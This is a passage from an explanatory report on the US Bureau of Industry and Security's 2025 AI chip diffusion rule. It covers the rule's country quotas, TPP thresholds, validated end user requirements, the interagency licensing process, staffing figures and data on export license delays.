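# Could the US Bureau of Industry and Security Run a Worldwide AI Chip Licensing Regime?

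## What was the worldwide chip licensing rule, and who would have run it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. In January 2025 it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, better known as the diffusion rule. Under the rule, anyone sending an advanced AI chip to any country would have needed a license or a standing exemption, and most countries would have had a quota of computing power. A smaller part of the rule covered model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The bureau never enforced any of it. The next administration shelved the rule two days before companies had to comply, and the bureau removed most of it from the regulations in November 2026.

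### What an export license is

An export license is the government's permission for a particular export of a controlled item. Later sales outside the United States can also need a license. If a company in Malaysia buys a server full of AI chips and later sells it to a company in Vietnam, the second sale is a re-export. If the Malaysian company instead sells the server to another company in the same city, that is an in-country transfer. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools.

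The power to demand licenses comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lawyers at the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, explain this authority in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The act lets the President regulate exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and assigns most of the work to the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and can require a license for anything on it.

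A license exception lets exporters ship without an individual license as long as they meet stated conditions. Where no exception applies, officials judge the application under a review policy set in the regulations. A presumption of approval means they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse, while a presumption of denial means they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise.

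### Why AI chips need one

The bureau first required licenses to export AI chips in October 2022, for shipments to China and to certain organizations on its blacklist, the Entity List. Its stated reasons were largely military. In the preamble to the 2025 rule, the bureau cited its earlier findings that China could use the chips to modernize its armed forces, improve the calculations behind weapons design and testing, and run mass surveillance. In October 2023 the bureau extended the controls to more countries. It also began requiring a license for deliveries anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo.

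Those earlier controls were based on the view that even a few chips were dangerous in certain hands. The diffusion rule also addressed concerns about a much wider range of users acquiring very large numbers of chips. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips working together for months, so a government that controls where large clusters are built has some control over where those models are developed.

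The bureau also cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls. A sale to a buyer in one of those countries ordinarily produced no license application for officials to review. The bureau reasoned that a worldwide requirement would let it examine any risky transaction and learn where the chips were, who had them and what they were for.

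### How the bureau measures a chip

To apply this kind of control, the bureau measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* explains that TPP is the chip's listed processing speed multiplied by the length of the operation in bits. The speed used must exclude "sparsity", a shortcut that raises the advertised figure by letting the chip skip zeros.

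Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when the bureau wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is the number of trillions multiplied by the bit length, so 989 times 16, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps the score from depending on which kind of arithmetic the maker advertises. An H100 runs roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so its TPP is about the same.

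The worldwide license requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, less than a third of an H100's score. It also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they delivered that performance from a small enough area of silicon.

TPP can be added across chips, so the same unit could be used for a single processor, a shipment or a whole country's quota. A server with eight H100s has a total of about 126,000 TPP. The default country quota was 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027. Harithas (2025) converts this to 49,901 H100s in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

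### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted the world into three groups, which commentators soon called tiers. The most favored group consisted of eighteen close partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bureau said it chose them because their governments had measures against diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled item to an unauthorized buyer, place or use, and because local conditions encouraged firms to use advanced AI in ways that served security interests shared with the United States. Exports to the eighteen formally required a license, but an exception let most of their companies buy without limit once they had certified that they would keep to certain conditions.

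The most restricted destinations were Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations label Country Group D:5. The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Burma, Syria and Venezuela. The rule kept the existing strict controls on these destinations, including a presumption of denial for applications to ship advanced chips there.

All other countries fell in between, and the bureau devised the quotas for them. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts approximately 120 of them. Harithas points out that the group included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland and the Baltic states as well as Yemen. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, officials would presume approval until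 a country had used up its quota and would refuse applications after that. Small orders and data center owners that the government had approved in advance, whom the regulations call validated end users, had separate routes that did not count against the quota.

A buyer's treatment under the rule depended on its location and on where it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. For example, a Saudi company's data center in Germany could not use the exception for partner countries. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore faced the same presumption of denial as its parent in China. Officials handling a case therefore had to know who owned the buyer as well as where the chips were going.

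### From announcement to removal

The bureau announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and published it two days later in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented on it. The rule took effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and some of the security requirements for data centers did not have to be met until January 2026. The bureau said the delay gave companies time to learn the rule and send in comments. Companies could use some of the new exceptions and authorizations at once, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The same web page had a dashboard for tracking each country's progress toward its quota. The bureau last updated it on 15 January 2025.

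On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO noticed that the department announced a rescission of the rule in the web version of the press release, but was only initiating one in the PDF version, dated a day earlier. The difference mattered legally because a US agency normally has to go through rulemaking to repeal a regulation, and Commerce later confirmed to GAO that it had not yet done so. In May 2026, GAO therefore found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect. It also concluded that the blanket decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. Commerce disagreed, arguing that the press release was just a first step.

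Exporters were left with a regulation that was still on the books but nobody applied, alongside older requirements that did apply. The bureau had to clear up at least one such confusion. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes guidance of 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 license requirement for companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau still held, including for their subsidiaries elsewhere.

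A new interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including several of its license exceptions and its control on model weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists two provisions that remain, an exception for companies that develop, make or store the chips and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items. The new rule's main purpose was to impose new controls on data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, and BIS's press announcement of it (2026) did not mention the diffusion rule.

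### The agency

The bureau says its mission is to advance US national security, foreign policy and economic objectives by maintaining effective export controls and treaty compliance and by supporting American technological leadership. Its officials so have to stop some sales while keeping legitimate trade moving, and they also fail if they are slow to answer a harmless application.

Historically the bureau has had two arms, described in GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit of its workforce and procedures. Export Administration writes the regulations, works with foreign governments on matching controls, and reviews license applications. Export Enforcement investigates violations, with special agents who have law enforcement powers, and runs the bureau's end-use checks. In these checks, an American official looks into a foreign buyer before the bureau grants a license, to see whether the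 buyer is what it claims to be, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be.

In fiscal year 2022 the bureau took on a third line of work when it added the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which deals with foreign threats to technology supply chains inside the United States. In January 2025, for example, the bureau issued a rule against certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software in internet-connected cars. GAO treats the office's mission as distinct from export controls, but its positions count toward the bureau's total of 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024. That total therefore overstates the staff available for licensing chips or checking on their buyers.

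The same people also license all kinds of other dual-use goods, some commercial satellite items and, since the State Department transferred them to the bureau in March 2020, certain firearms and ammunition. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a large set of new controls, and closer scrutiny of exports to China added more work. A worldwide chip rule would have increased this workload further.

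The bureau shares licensing decisions with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which can review any application it receives but may leave some types to the bureau. Each department recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case moves up through a dispute process outlined in a 1995 executive order, and the bureau records the final decision. Under the diffusion rule, the same three departments would have helped vet data center owners seeking advance approval and review the quotas for later years. Adding staff at the bureau would therefore have solved only part of any shortage, because applications can also be held up by reviewers at the other departments.

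Export Administration would have handled most of the new paperwork, and Export Enforcement would have had to find out whether chips had stayed with their buyers. The compliance date passed without enforcement, so neither arm had to run the system, and there is no record of how they would have done. The remaining way to judge whether the bureau could have handled the workload is to compare the work the rule would have created with the bureau's people, money, licensing speed and reach abroad.

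## What would officials have had to do under the rule?

Under the diffusion rule, officials would have kept a running total of licensed computing power for each of about 120 countries. They would also have collected certificates for sales that needed no license, and supervised data center owners they had approved in advance. The regulation lists most of these jobs, but the bureau left several procedures open or described them one way in the preamble and another in the regulation itself. Officials would have had to settle those points before handling the affected cases.

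### Licenses and country quotas

Companies apply for export licenses through the bureau's online system, SNAP-R. For AI chips going to countries with quotas, BIS required a separate application for each country, so an exporter with customers in India and Brazil would have filed twice. The applicant had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract and enter the total TPP of each item, which is the sum of the TPP of its chips.

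Requiring a purchase order made it harder to reserve quota for chips that nobody had ordered. The order could be conditional on the license, but it had to be for a real sale, and officials would generally license no more than the quantity on it. These licenses would normally last one year, while most export licenses last four. A company that needed eighteen months to fill a data center would have had to request a longer license at the start or an extension later, and officials would have had to make another decision in either case.

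Officials would have had to add up the TPP they had licensed to each country and stop approving applications once the total reached that country's quota, which by default was 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

The quota limited a country's installed base, the chips actually in place there, but officials would have tracked it by adding up licenses. Some licensed chips would never ship, and others would later break or leave the country. The bureau wrote in the preamble that chips would stop counting after loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale. To apply this, officials in Washington would have had to learn when processors failed in, for example, a private data center in Chile. Validated end users had to report such losses, but the rule did not require similar reports from ordinary license holders. Officials could have made reporting a condition of each license, but they would then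 have had more reports to read. The regulation also had no procedure for returning the unused part of an expired license to the quota.

The preamble and the regulation differed on the period to count. One passage of the preamble describes adding up the TPP licensed "in a given calendar year". The regulation, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces without the preamble, uses a cumulative count starting in 2025. A country that received 400 million TPP a year would pass the limit in the second year under the cumulative count, but never under the yearly one. Only the regulation is binding, so the cumulative count would presumably have applied.

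The rule was less clear about a Saudi company that wanted a license for a data center in Germany. Officials would presume approval under one paragraph of the regulation, because the chips were going to a partner country. They would apply a quota under the next paragraph, because the company had its headquarters in a country subject to one. BIS explained on its public page about the rule that licensed chips count against the host country's quota, but that does not settle the matter because Germany had no quota.

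A country could as much as double its quota if its government assured the United States that it would protect the chips. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives the doubled quota as 1.58 billion TPP, or roughly 100,000 high-end chips. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks, and the bureau would then add the country to a list in the regulations. That list was empty when the rule came out. An exporter that wanted to exceed a quota was supposed to say so in its license application and provide contact details for the right officials in the buyer's government, so a single application could have started a diplomatic negotiation.

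The bureau's public dashboard was a PDF table listing each country's allocation and the TPP licensed to it so far. The first version was dated 15 January 2025. The bureau planned to fill in the table from the purchase orders that came with license applications. It updated the dashboard at least once, since a later copy of its page is dated 10 February 2025. By then the bureau had moved the start of the count from 1 January to 13 January.

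Exporters relying on an out-of-date table might have signed contracts for computing power that officials had already licensed to someone else. Even an accurate table would not have shown who was ahead of them in line. The regulation did not specify how to divide the remaining quota if pending applications exceeded it.

The bureau set no quotas beyond 2027 because, it said, national security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing. Each year, it was to review later quotas and the separate ceilings for nationally approved data center owners with the other three departments.

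### Orders that needed no license

A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a license if neither it nor its ultimate parent was based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This is about 1,700 H100s, which the bureau considered well below the number needed to train the most advanced models. The limit covered purchases from all sellers combined, and subsidiaries of the same ultimate parent had to share it.

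Officials did not have to approve shipments under the exception or the paperwork for them. Before shipping, the seller had to get a signed certificate in which the buyer agreed not to pass the chips on to prohibited users and certified that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under the exception that year. The seller then had to email a copy to the bureau within 30 days of the shipment. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, the seller also had to email the bureau beforehand. Buyers had to email the bureau once they reached the yearly limit.

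A seller would have known only its own sales, so it would have had to rely on the buyer's word about the rest. The bureau could have added up shipments from different sellers, but the certificate did not have to state the number of chips, so officials would have needed export filings or the sellers' records to find the quantities. They would also have had to notice when several buyers belonged to one owner. In the preamble, the bureau described a further promise that the new order would not take the buyer over the limit, but it left this promise out of the certificate wording in the regulation.

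The exception covered direct exports and re-exports, but not sales through distributors or transfers within a country. If a university in a quota country bought one AI server from a reseller in its own city, the sale would have needed a license, with a purchase order and a TPP total.

Companies that used the exception for partner countries had to sign a certificate only once. They promised not to pass the chips to companies from outside the partner countries and the United States without the bureau's permission, or rent computing power to them for training the most advanced models. The seller kept the certificate on file and had to send it to the bureau only if the buyer's cumulative total reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. The bureau would therefore have received no certificate for a Spanish company's 10,000-chip cluster in Spain, while a Portuguese company's license for a cluster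 of the same size in Portugal would have used a fifth of Portugal's quota.

Private companies that developed, made or stored the chips had their own exception. They had to keep records of the controlled items entering and leaving each facility and update these records at least every six months, but they did not have to submit them routinely.

Some chips, such as high-end gaming cards, are powerful enough to fall under the controls but are not designed or marketed for data centers. For almost all destinations, the rule exempted these chips and did not require exporters to notify the bureau. For sales to China and other arms-embargoed destinations, exporters had to notify the bureau at least 25 days ahead. Under the rule, officials from several agencies would then check whether the buyer had ties to a military or intelligence organization, how much memory bandwidth the chip had, and whether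 it would become part of a computing cluster. The bureau expected these criteria to speed up its reviews.

### Data center owners approved in advance

A validated end user could receive chips without a license for each shipment. The owner of the chips had to apply, and if another company operated them, that company needed its own approval. A single data center could therefore have required two investigations.

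Companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country could apply for universal status, which covered data centers anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. The bureau was to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete application. An owner that could not vouch for everything itself, for example because a contractor guarded the building, had to include signed certifications from the other companies involved. Officials could not require anything beyond the rule's standard list as a condition of granting the original application.

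After approval, the company had to give the bureau 180 days' notice before any chips went to a new data center, so that officials could add the site to a public list in the regulations. It also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a country it had not already mentioned. The bureau could respond to the 60-day notices by requiring a license or adding conditions. The rule did not require a reply, but officials would have had to read each notice promptly to use that power.

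Universal status came with limits on where a company's AI computing power could be:

- no more than 25% outside the partner countries and the United States
- no more than 7% in any single country outside that group
- for companies with headquarters in the United States, no more than 50% outside the United States.

An American company with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore have up to 500,000 abroad. Up to 250,000 of those could be outside the partner countries, with at most 70,000 (7%) in a single country such as the United Arab Emirates. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimated that 7% would likely be hundreds of thousands of chips. A company would need almost 2.9 million chips in total for 7% to be 200,000.

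To check these percentages, officials would have needed to know a company's entire stock of AI chips, including those held by its parents and subsidiaries. Much of that stock would have been in the United States and so would not have appeared in export license records. A company's share abroad would also have risen whenever it retired old chips at home, even if it shipped no chips abroad.

National status covered only one country, so a company needed a separate authorization for each country where it wanted to operate. Companies from anywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries could apply. Officials could impose extra requirements depending on the location's risks, and the bureau set itself no deadline for deciding.

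Each approved company had a ceiling in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP (40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.064 billion (320,000 H100s) in 2027. The ceiling rose by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by about 50,000 a quarter for the rest of that year. The bureau chose the figures to keep the companies' data centers about twelve months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

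Chips obtained under national status did not count against the country's quota, and several companies in the same country could hold that status. By 2027, one approved company could have had more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary license holders in its country combined. Companies with large plans therefore had a strong reason to apply, and officials would have received a much larger file with each application than with a license application.

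The rule was inconsistent about whether national status also required an agreement between governments. The section on applications said that assurances from the host government "may be sought", but the supplement containing the conditions for approval made a company eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. On the stricter reading, American diplomats would have had to reach an arrangement with a country before the bureau could approve any company from it. If either government later withdrew, the bureau could revoke those companies' status.

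The same supplement contains nineteen numbered paragraphs of conditions, most of which applied to both kinds of status. Many would have required officials to assess the company, including its finances, its managers' connections to China or other embargoed countries, any joint research with certain foreign militaries, and whether it had a credible plan to respect human rights. Applicants had to report every investment from embargoed countries, except that companies traded mainly on an American or partner country's stock exchange could leave out stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower.

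The security conditions followed FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. Every data center needed round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a fifteen-minute response time, and its server core could not have windows. An accredited private assessor had to attest each year that the site met the main security standard, and the company had to make the result available to the bureau.

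Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the approved country. The bureau gave the example of timing messages to nearby secure servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine that replies within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometers away. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a congested network can also delay a message from a nearby machine.

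Each approved company had to send the bureau four reports a year. By 15 January and 15 July it had to submit an inventory of the chips it had received, with dates, and a national validated end user had to add a list of its customers. By 1 February and 1 August it had to account more broadly for its own chips and those of its parents and subsidiaries, including purchases, transfers, installations and losses. Companies that re-exported chips to validated end users also had to report twice a year, so officials could have compared their figures with the recipients'. The bureau also committed to reviewing records periodically, and companies had to allow on-site reviews on request.

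Approved companies also needed permission to train the most advanced models outside the United States and the partner countries. This applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations whose developers had not published the weights. The rule exempted any model less capable than the best model with published weights, so the cutoff would have risen as open models improved. The AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models, and the Department of Energy were to help determine the cutoff.

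### An order for 10,000 chips

Suppose a Portuguese cloud company with no foreign parent wants to buy 10,000 H100s from an American server maker. The order comes to about 158 million TPP, a fifth of Portugal's quota. Splitting it into small orders would take six calendar years, so the company needs a license or national status.

For a license, the two companies sign a purchase order, and the server maker files the application with the TPP total. Officials would then have to do the following:

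1. Confirm that the chips are what the application describes and check the TPP total.
2. Establish that neither the buyer nor an ultimate parent has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.
3. Look up how much of Portugal's quota is left.
4. Circulate the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and resolve any disagreement.
5. Decide whether to have someone check on the buyer in Portugal first.
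6. Issue a one-year license for up to 10,000 chips, with any conditions.
7. Add 158 million TPP to Portugal's total and update the dashboard.
8. Decide whether to check on the chips after delivery.

If officials approved four such orders, a fifth would exceed the quota by fewer than a hundred chips. The regulation did not specify whether officials could license the part of the order within the quota or had to refuse all of it. The Portuguese company's next purchase would start again at step 1.

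If the company applied for national status instead, it would have to prepare a much larger application, describing its security, suppliers, customers and any ties to embargoed countries. The officials' list would also change:

1. Seek assurances from the Portuguese government, or confirm that an arrangement exists.
2. Find out whether another company will operate the chips, and if so, review that company too.
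3. Examine ownership, security and customers together with the other departments.
4. Choose any extra conditions for this location.
5. Send an authorization letter and add the company to the public list in the regulations.
6. Read the four reports a year, obtain the yearly security attestation and compare the number of chips with the current ceiling.
7. Review the company's records periodically, if necessary at the data center.

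The 10,000 chips are a quarter of the lowest ceiling, so the company could buy them all at once and add more later without applying again. Officials could no longer examine each order, and they would have to supervise the company for as long as it kept its status. The company would need a new authorization to expand into Poland.

The company might also have bought the chips under a license before gaining national status. In its FAQ, the bureau described such a company as receiving its own allocation, separate from the country's quota. It did not explain whether officials should then subtract the 158 million TPP from Portugal's total.

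On either route, companies would have supplied most of the information, and officials would have had to decide whether to believe it. They could have checked some claims from Washington, but would have needed someone at the site to check others.

| Claim | Who had to supply it | What officials could check remotely | What would take a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is for 10,000 H100s | Exporter | Purchase order and chip specifications | Nothing before delivery |
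| The buyer has no parent in an embargoed country | Exporter and buyer | Company registers and intelligence reports | Whether a little-known buyer has a real business at its address |
| A buyer is within the small-order limit | Buyer | Sellers' emails and export filings | Whether supposedly separate buyers share a site |
| The chips are in the approved data center | Buyer or validated end user | Inventories, sellers' reports and message timing | Whether the chips in the racks match the inventory |
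| The data center is secure | Validated end user | The private assessor's yearly attestation | Whether guards and access controls work as described |
| Only permitted customers use the chips | Validated end user | Customer lists and usage records | Whether records kept on site match those sent to Washington |

For the yearly attestation, a private assessor would have done part of this checking. The rule required the assessor to certify the security controls but not to count the chips independently. Message timing alone could show that a machine was nearby, but not that the other 9,999 chips were with it. The bureau set no minimum number of on-site reviews and no interval between them, so the amount of in-person checking would have depended on how many officials it could send.

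## How many license applications can the bureau handle, and how quickly?

In fiscal year 2023 the bureau processed 37,943 export license applications and took 38 days on average. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 and took 62 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. The legal limit is 90 days. These totals cover everything the bureau licenses, and applications under the diffusion rule would have added to them.

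### From filing to decision

Suppose again that an American server maker applies for a license to ship 10,000 H100s to a cloud company in Portugal. The clock starts when the bureau registers the application in its electronic processing system. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the part of the export regulations on processing applications, the bureau then has 90 calendar days to settle the case or refer it to the President. If every stage takes as long as the regulation permits, the schedule looks like this:

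1. Days 1 to 9: The bureau checks that the exporter has classified the chips correctly and asks for any missing documents. It can then approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, or send the file to the other departments.
2. Days 10 to 39: The Departments of Defense, Energy and State each have 30 days to recommend approval or denial.
3. Days 40 to 53: If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair, a Commerce appointee, considers their recommendations and decides.
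4. Days 54 to 69: A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which has 11 days to decide by majority vote.
5. Days 70 to 85: A department that still objects has 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, whose voting members are the Secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. The board also has 11 days and decides by majority.
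6. Days 86 to 90: A department that the board has outvoted has 5 days to appeal to the President.

The stages add up to exactly 90 days, so a dispute that goes through every stage has no spare time. Most cases presumably end much sooner, since the average in 2023 was 38 days, just under the 39-day deadline for the other departments to answer. Disputes also take up the time of increasingly senior people. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can appeal to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of a department can appeal to the Review Board.

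Several kinds of waiting do not count toward the 90 days. The count pauses while the exporter answers questions. It can also pause while an American official checks on the buyer in Portugal, or while the State Department seeks assurances from the Portuguese government, provided officials send those requests within five days of deciding they need them. Because the diffusion rule required such assurances, an exporter seeking to exceed one of its quotas could have waited far longer than 90 days without the bureau missing its deadline. The count also goes back to zero if the bureau returns a faulty application and the exporter files it again.

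Denials take longer than approvals. The bureau must notify the exporter within 5 days of deciding to deny an application. The exporter then has 20 days to respond, and the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice unless the bureau reverses it. The bureau denied only 2% of applications in fiscal 2023, according to Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters story.

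The deadlines bind the other departments more tightly than the bureau. If a department sends no recommendation within 30 days, the regulation treats it as having no objection. If the bureau misses its 90-day limit, the exporter still cannot ship without a license. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2026) announces a House bill that would direct the bureau to decide within 90 days. That limit already exists, so the bill's requirements for reports to Congress and an audit of the review process would probably have more effect than its deadline.

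### Separate classified and unclassified systems

Reviewers at the other departments spend part of their 30 days searching for information in several places. GAO found that the bureau processes applications in an unclassified internal system called CUESS, then passes them to the other departments through USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system. The bureau keeps background documents on a classified SharePoint site and sends further material by classified email before meetings on disputed cases.

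The documents on the SharePoint site include Bona Fides Information Reports, in which the bureau assesses the risk that a foreign buyer will misuse or divert a product. A reviewer would particularly want one when a little-known company orders thousands of AI chips. However, only a limited number of people at Defense and Energy could open the site, and giving more of them access took time. The bureau did not upload the reports to USXPORTS, so Energy officials did not always know that a report existed or that someone had requested one.

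Reviewers told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying an application to get more information about it, because a denial recommendation starts the dispute process, in which all the departments receive additional information. A case could therefore go to the Operating Committee even when the departments did not actually disagree about the export. GAO did not count these cases or estimate how many days they added.

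License conditions caused further disputes. Defense officials said the bureau had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. The bureau acknowledged doing so for five and said those conditions were redundant or did not apply to the transaction. Defense learned of the changes only when its reviewers looked up the old licenses as precedents for new applications. In 2023 the bureau agreed to bring such cases back for interagency discussion instead of removing conditions itself, although it told GAO that escalating cases slows processing.

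License conditions would have been especially important under the diffusion rule, because officials would have needed them to make ordinary license holders report lost or relocated chips. The departments would have had to agree on the wording and trust the bureau to keep it in the issued license.

The bureau and the Defense Department would both have to work on a fix. The bureau could change CUESS so that its documents pass into USXPORTS, but it told GAO that Defense would have to add any new information-sharing functions to USXPORTS. In its 2025 budget request, the bureau asked for $3.5 million to start modernizing its technology, but a stopgap law then held its funding at the 2024 level.

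### More applications, but no more positions

The bureau processed 24,782 license applications in fiscal 2013 and 37,943 in fiscal 2023, an increase of 53%. Export Administration, the unit that handles them, had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, with some fluctuation in between. Applications per position therefore rose from about 114 to about 174.

The same unit also handled companies' requests to classify their products, which fell from 5,577 to 3,700 a year. Together, those requests, license determinations, and reviews of which agency controls a product fell by about 1,700, while license applications rose by more than 13,000. The number of organizations that officials added to the Entity List each year rose from 185 to 465, and each addition required research and interagency agreement.

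This record is some evidence that the bureau could have taken on more work under the diffusion rule. At 174 applications per position, another thousand applications would have required about six more positions. This estimate is rough because many of the 218 positions are for writing regulations or other work, and the average application is probably easier than one for a large AI cluster. The bureau's figures for GAO did not include how long each task takes or how many people it needs, so a better estimate is hard to make.

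A workforce plan would normally contain that information. The bureau last made one in 2016, with an assessment of its tasks, how often they arose and how long they took. The plan was supposed to guide budgets for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Bureau officials could not explain what had happened to it because the people who worked on it had left. They told GAO they now plan one year at a time, partly because their funding is volatile.

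The bureau wrote a workload assessment in March 2024, ten months before the diffusion rule. It told GAO it had used a staffing model to forecast demand and identify gaps. When GAO asked for the underlying analysis, the bureau provided material that did not include the model. GAO concluded in June 2025 that the bureau still had no comprehensive long-term plan and recommended that it make one.

There is no sign that the bureau has since estimated how many people its licensing work requires. Commerce agreed with the recommendation at the time, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to any of the report's recommendations. GAO lists all four as open, including the one on access to information. The bureau issued a worldwide licensing rule, and later lost many of its staff, without having published such an estimate.

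### How long exporters wait

By the bureau's figures, the average processing time was 38 days in fiscal 2023, 60 days in calendar 2024 and 62 days in calendar 2025. Critics of the current leadership usually leave out the 2024 figure. Zheng (2026) compares 62 days with 38 in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, a survey report for the US-China Business Council, a trade group. Senator Elizabeth Warren made the same comparison in a letter to the bureau (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). If the 2024 figure is right, 22 days of the 24-day increase came before the administration changed in January 2025.

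The current leadership is the only source for the 60-day figure, and it has an interest in showing that little changed since it took over. The bureau's annual report for fiscal 2024 could confirm or correct the figure, but Warren was still asking for a copy in July 2026. Even so, it is the most relevant figure for judging the diffusion rule. Export Administration had only 14 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024, so an almost fully staffed unit was already taking about two months per application before the rule came out.

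Chip companies report longer waits. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), which also appeared as TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, gives an average of 76 days for the first half of 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, collected that figure from its members, and it covers chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The story says the wait roughly doubled from 38 days in fiscal 2023, but the earlier figure is the bureau's average for all products and destinations, so the two are not directly comparable.

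A person familiar with the bureau's operations also told Bloomberg that chips for allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or if the end user is on a US blacklist. If so, the 76-day sample consists largely of cases that would have taken longer than average in any year. Measuring how much the chip companies' waits had grown would require their own average for 2023.

Two surveys from 2026 describe much longer delays. For *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) surveyed 31 technology exporters between January and March. Of these, 56% reported an average wait above 180 days, and a third reported 300 days or more. Only 22% reported an average within the legal limit. About two-thirds of the firms were in the semiconductor industry. CSIS reached the firms through trade associations that want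 faster licensing, and it warns that those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

Of the 31 companies that responded to Zheng's July 2026 survey, two-thirds had waited at least three months for a license, and 31% had waited one to two years. These are shares of companies, so they don't measure how many applications were late. A company with fifty quick approvals and one application stuck for a year would be among the 31%.

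| Waiting time | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 days on average | Fiscal 2023 | All applications the bureau processed | CSIS, citing the bureau |
| 60 days on average | 2024 | All applications the bureau processed | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 76 days on average | January to June 2025 | Chip companies' exports to allied countries | TTNews |
| 62 days on average | 2025 | All applications the bureau processed | Bureau of Industry and Security |
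| Average above 180 days at 56% of firms | Survey in early 2026 | 31 technology exporters, mostly in semiconductors | CSIS |
| Three months or more at 66% of firms | Survey in July 2026 | 31 companies, many of them exporting to China | Zheng |

The official averages and the surveys could both be accurate. The bureau calculates its average from the applications it has processed, so undecided applications do not affect it. If officials decide 90 applications in 30 days each and leave 10 pending for a year, the average for that year is 30 days. The annual report does not give a median, the number of pending applications or separate figures for chips, any of which would help show whether very old cases have built up.

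Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of license applications were in limbo, but the bureau would have had about 4,000 in progress on an ordinary day at the pace of fiscal 2023 (104 a day for 38 days), and about 5,200 at the pace of 2025. A large number of pending applications therefore doesn't prove much unless we know how long they have been pending. In the same story, a US official called the backlog the lengthiest in more than three decades, which is more worrying because it concerns time.

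### Why the bureau processed fewer applications in 2025

The bureau processed about 25% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, according to two people who described the data to Bloomberg. The official total of 30,500 is about 20% below the fiscal 2023 total. Both percentages can be correct if the bureau processed about 40,700 applications in 2024.

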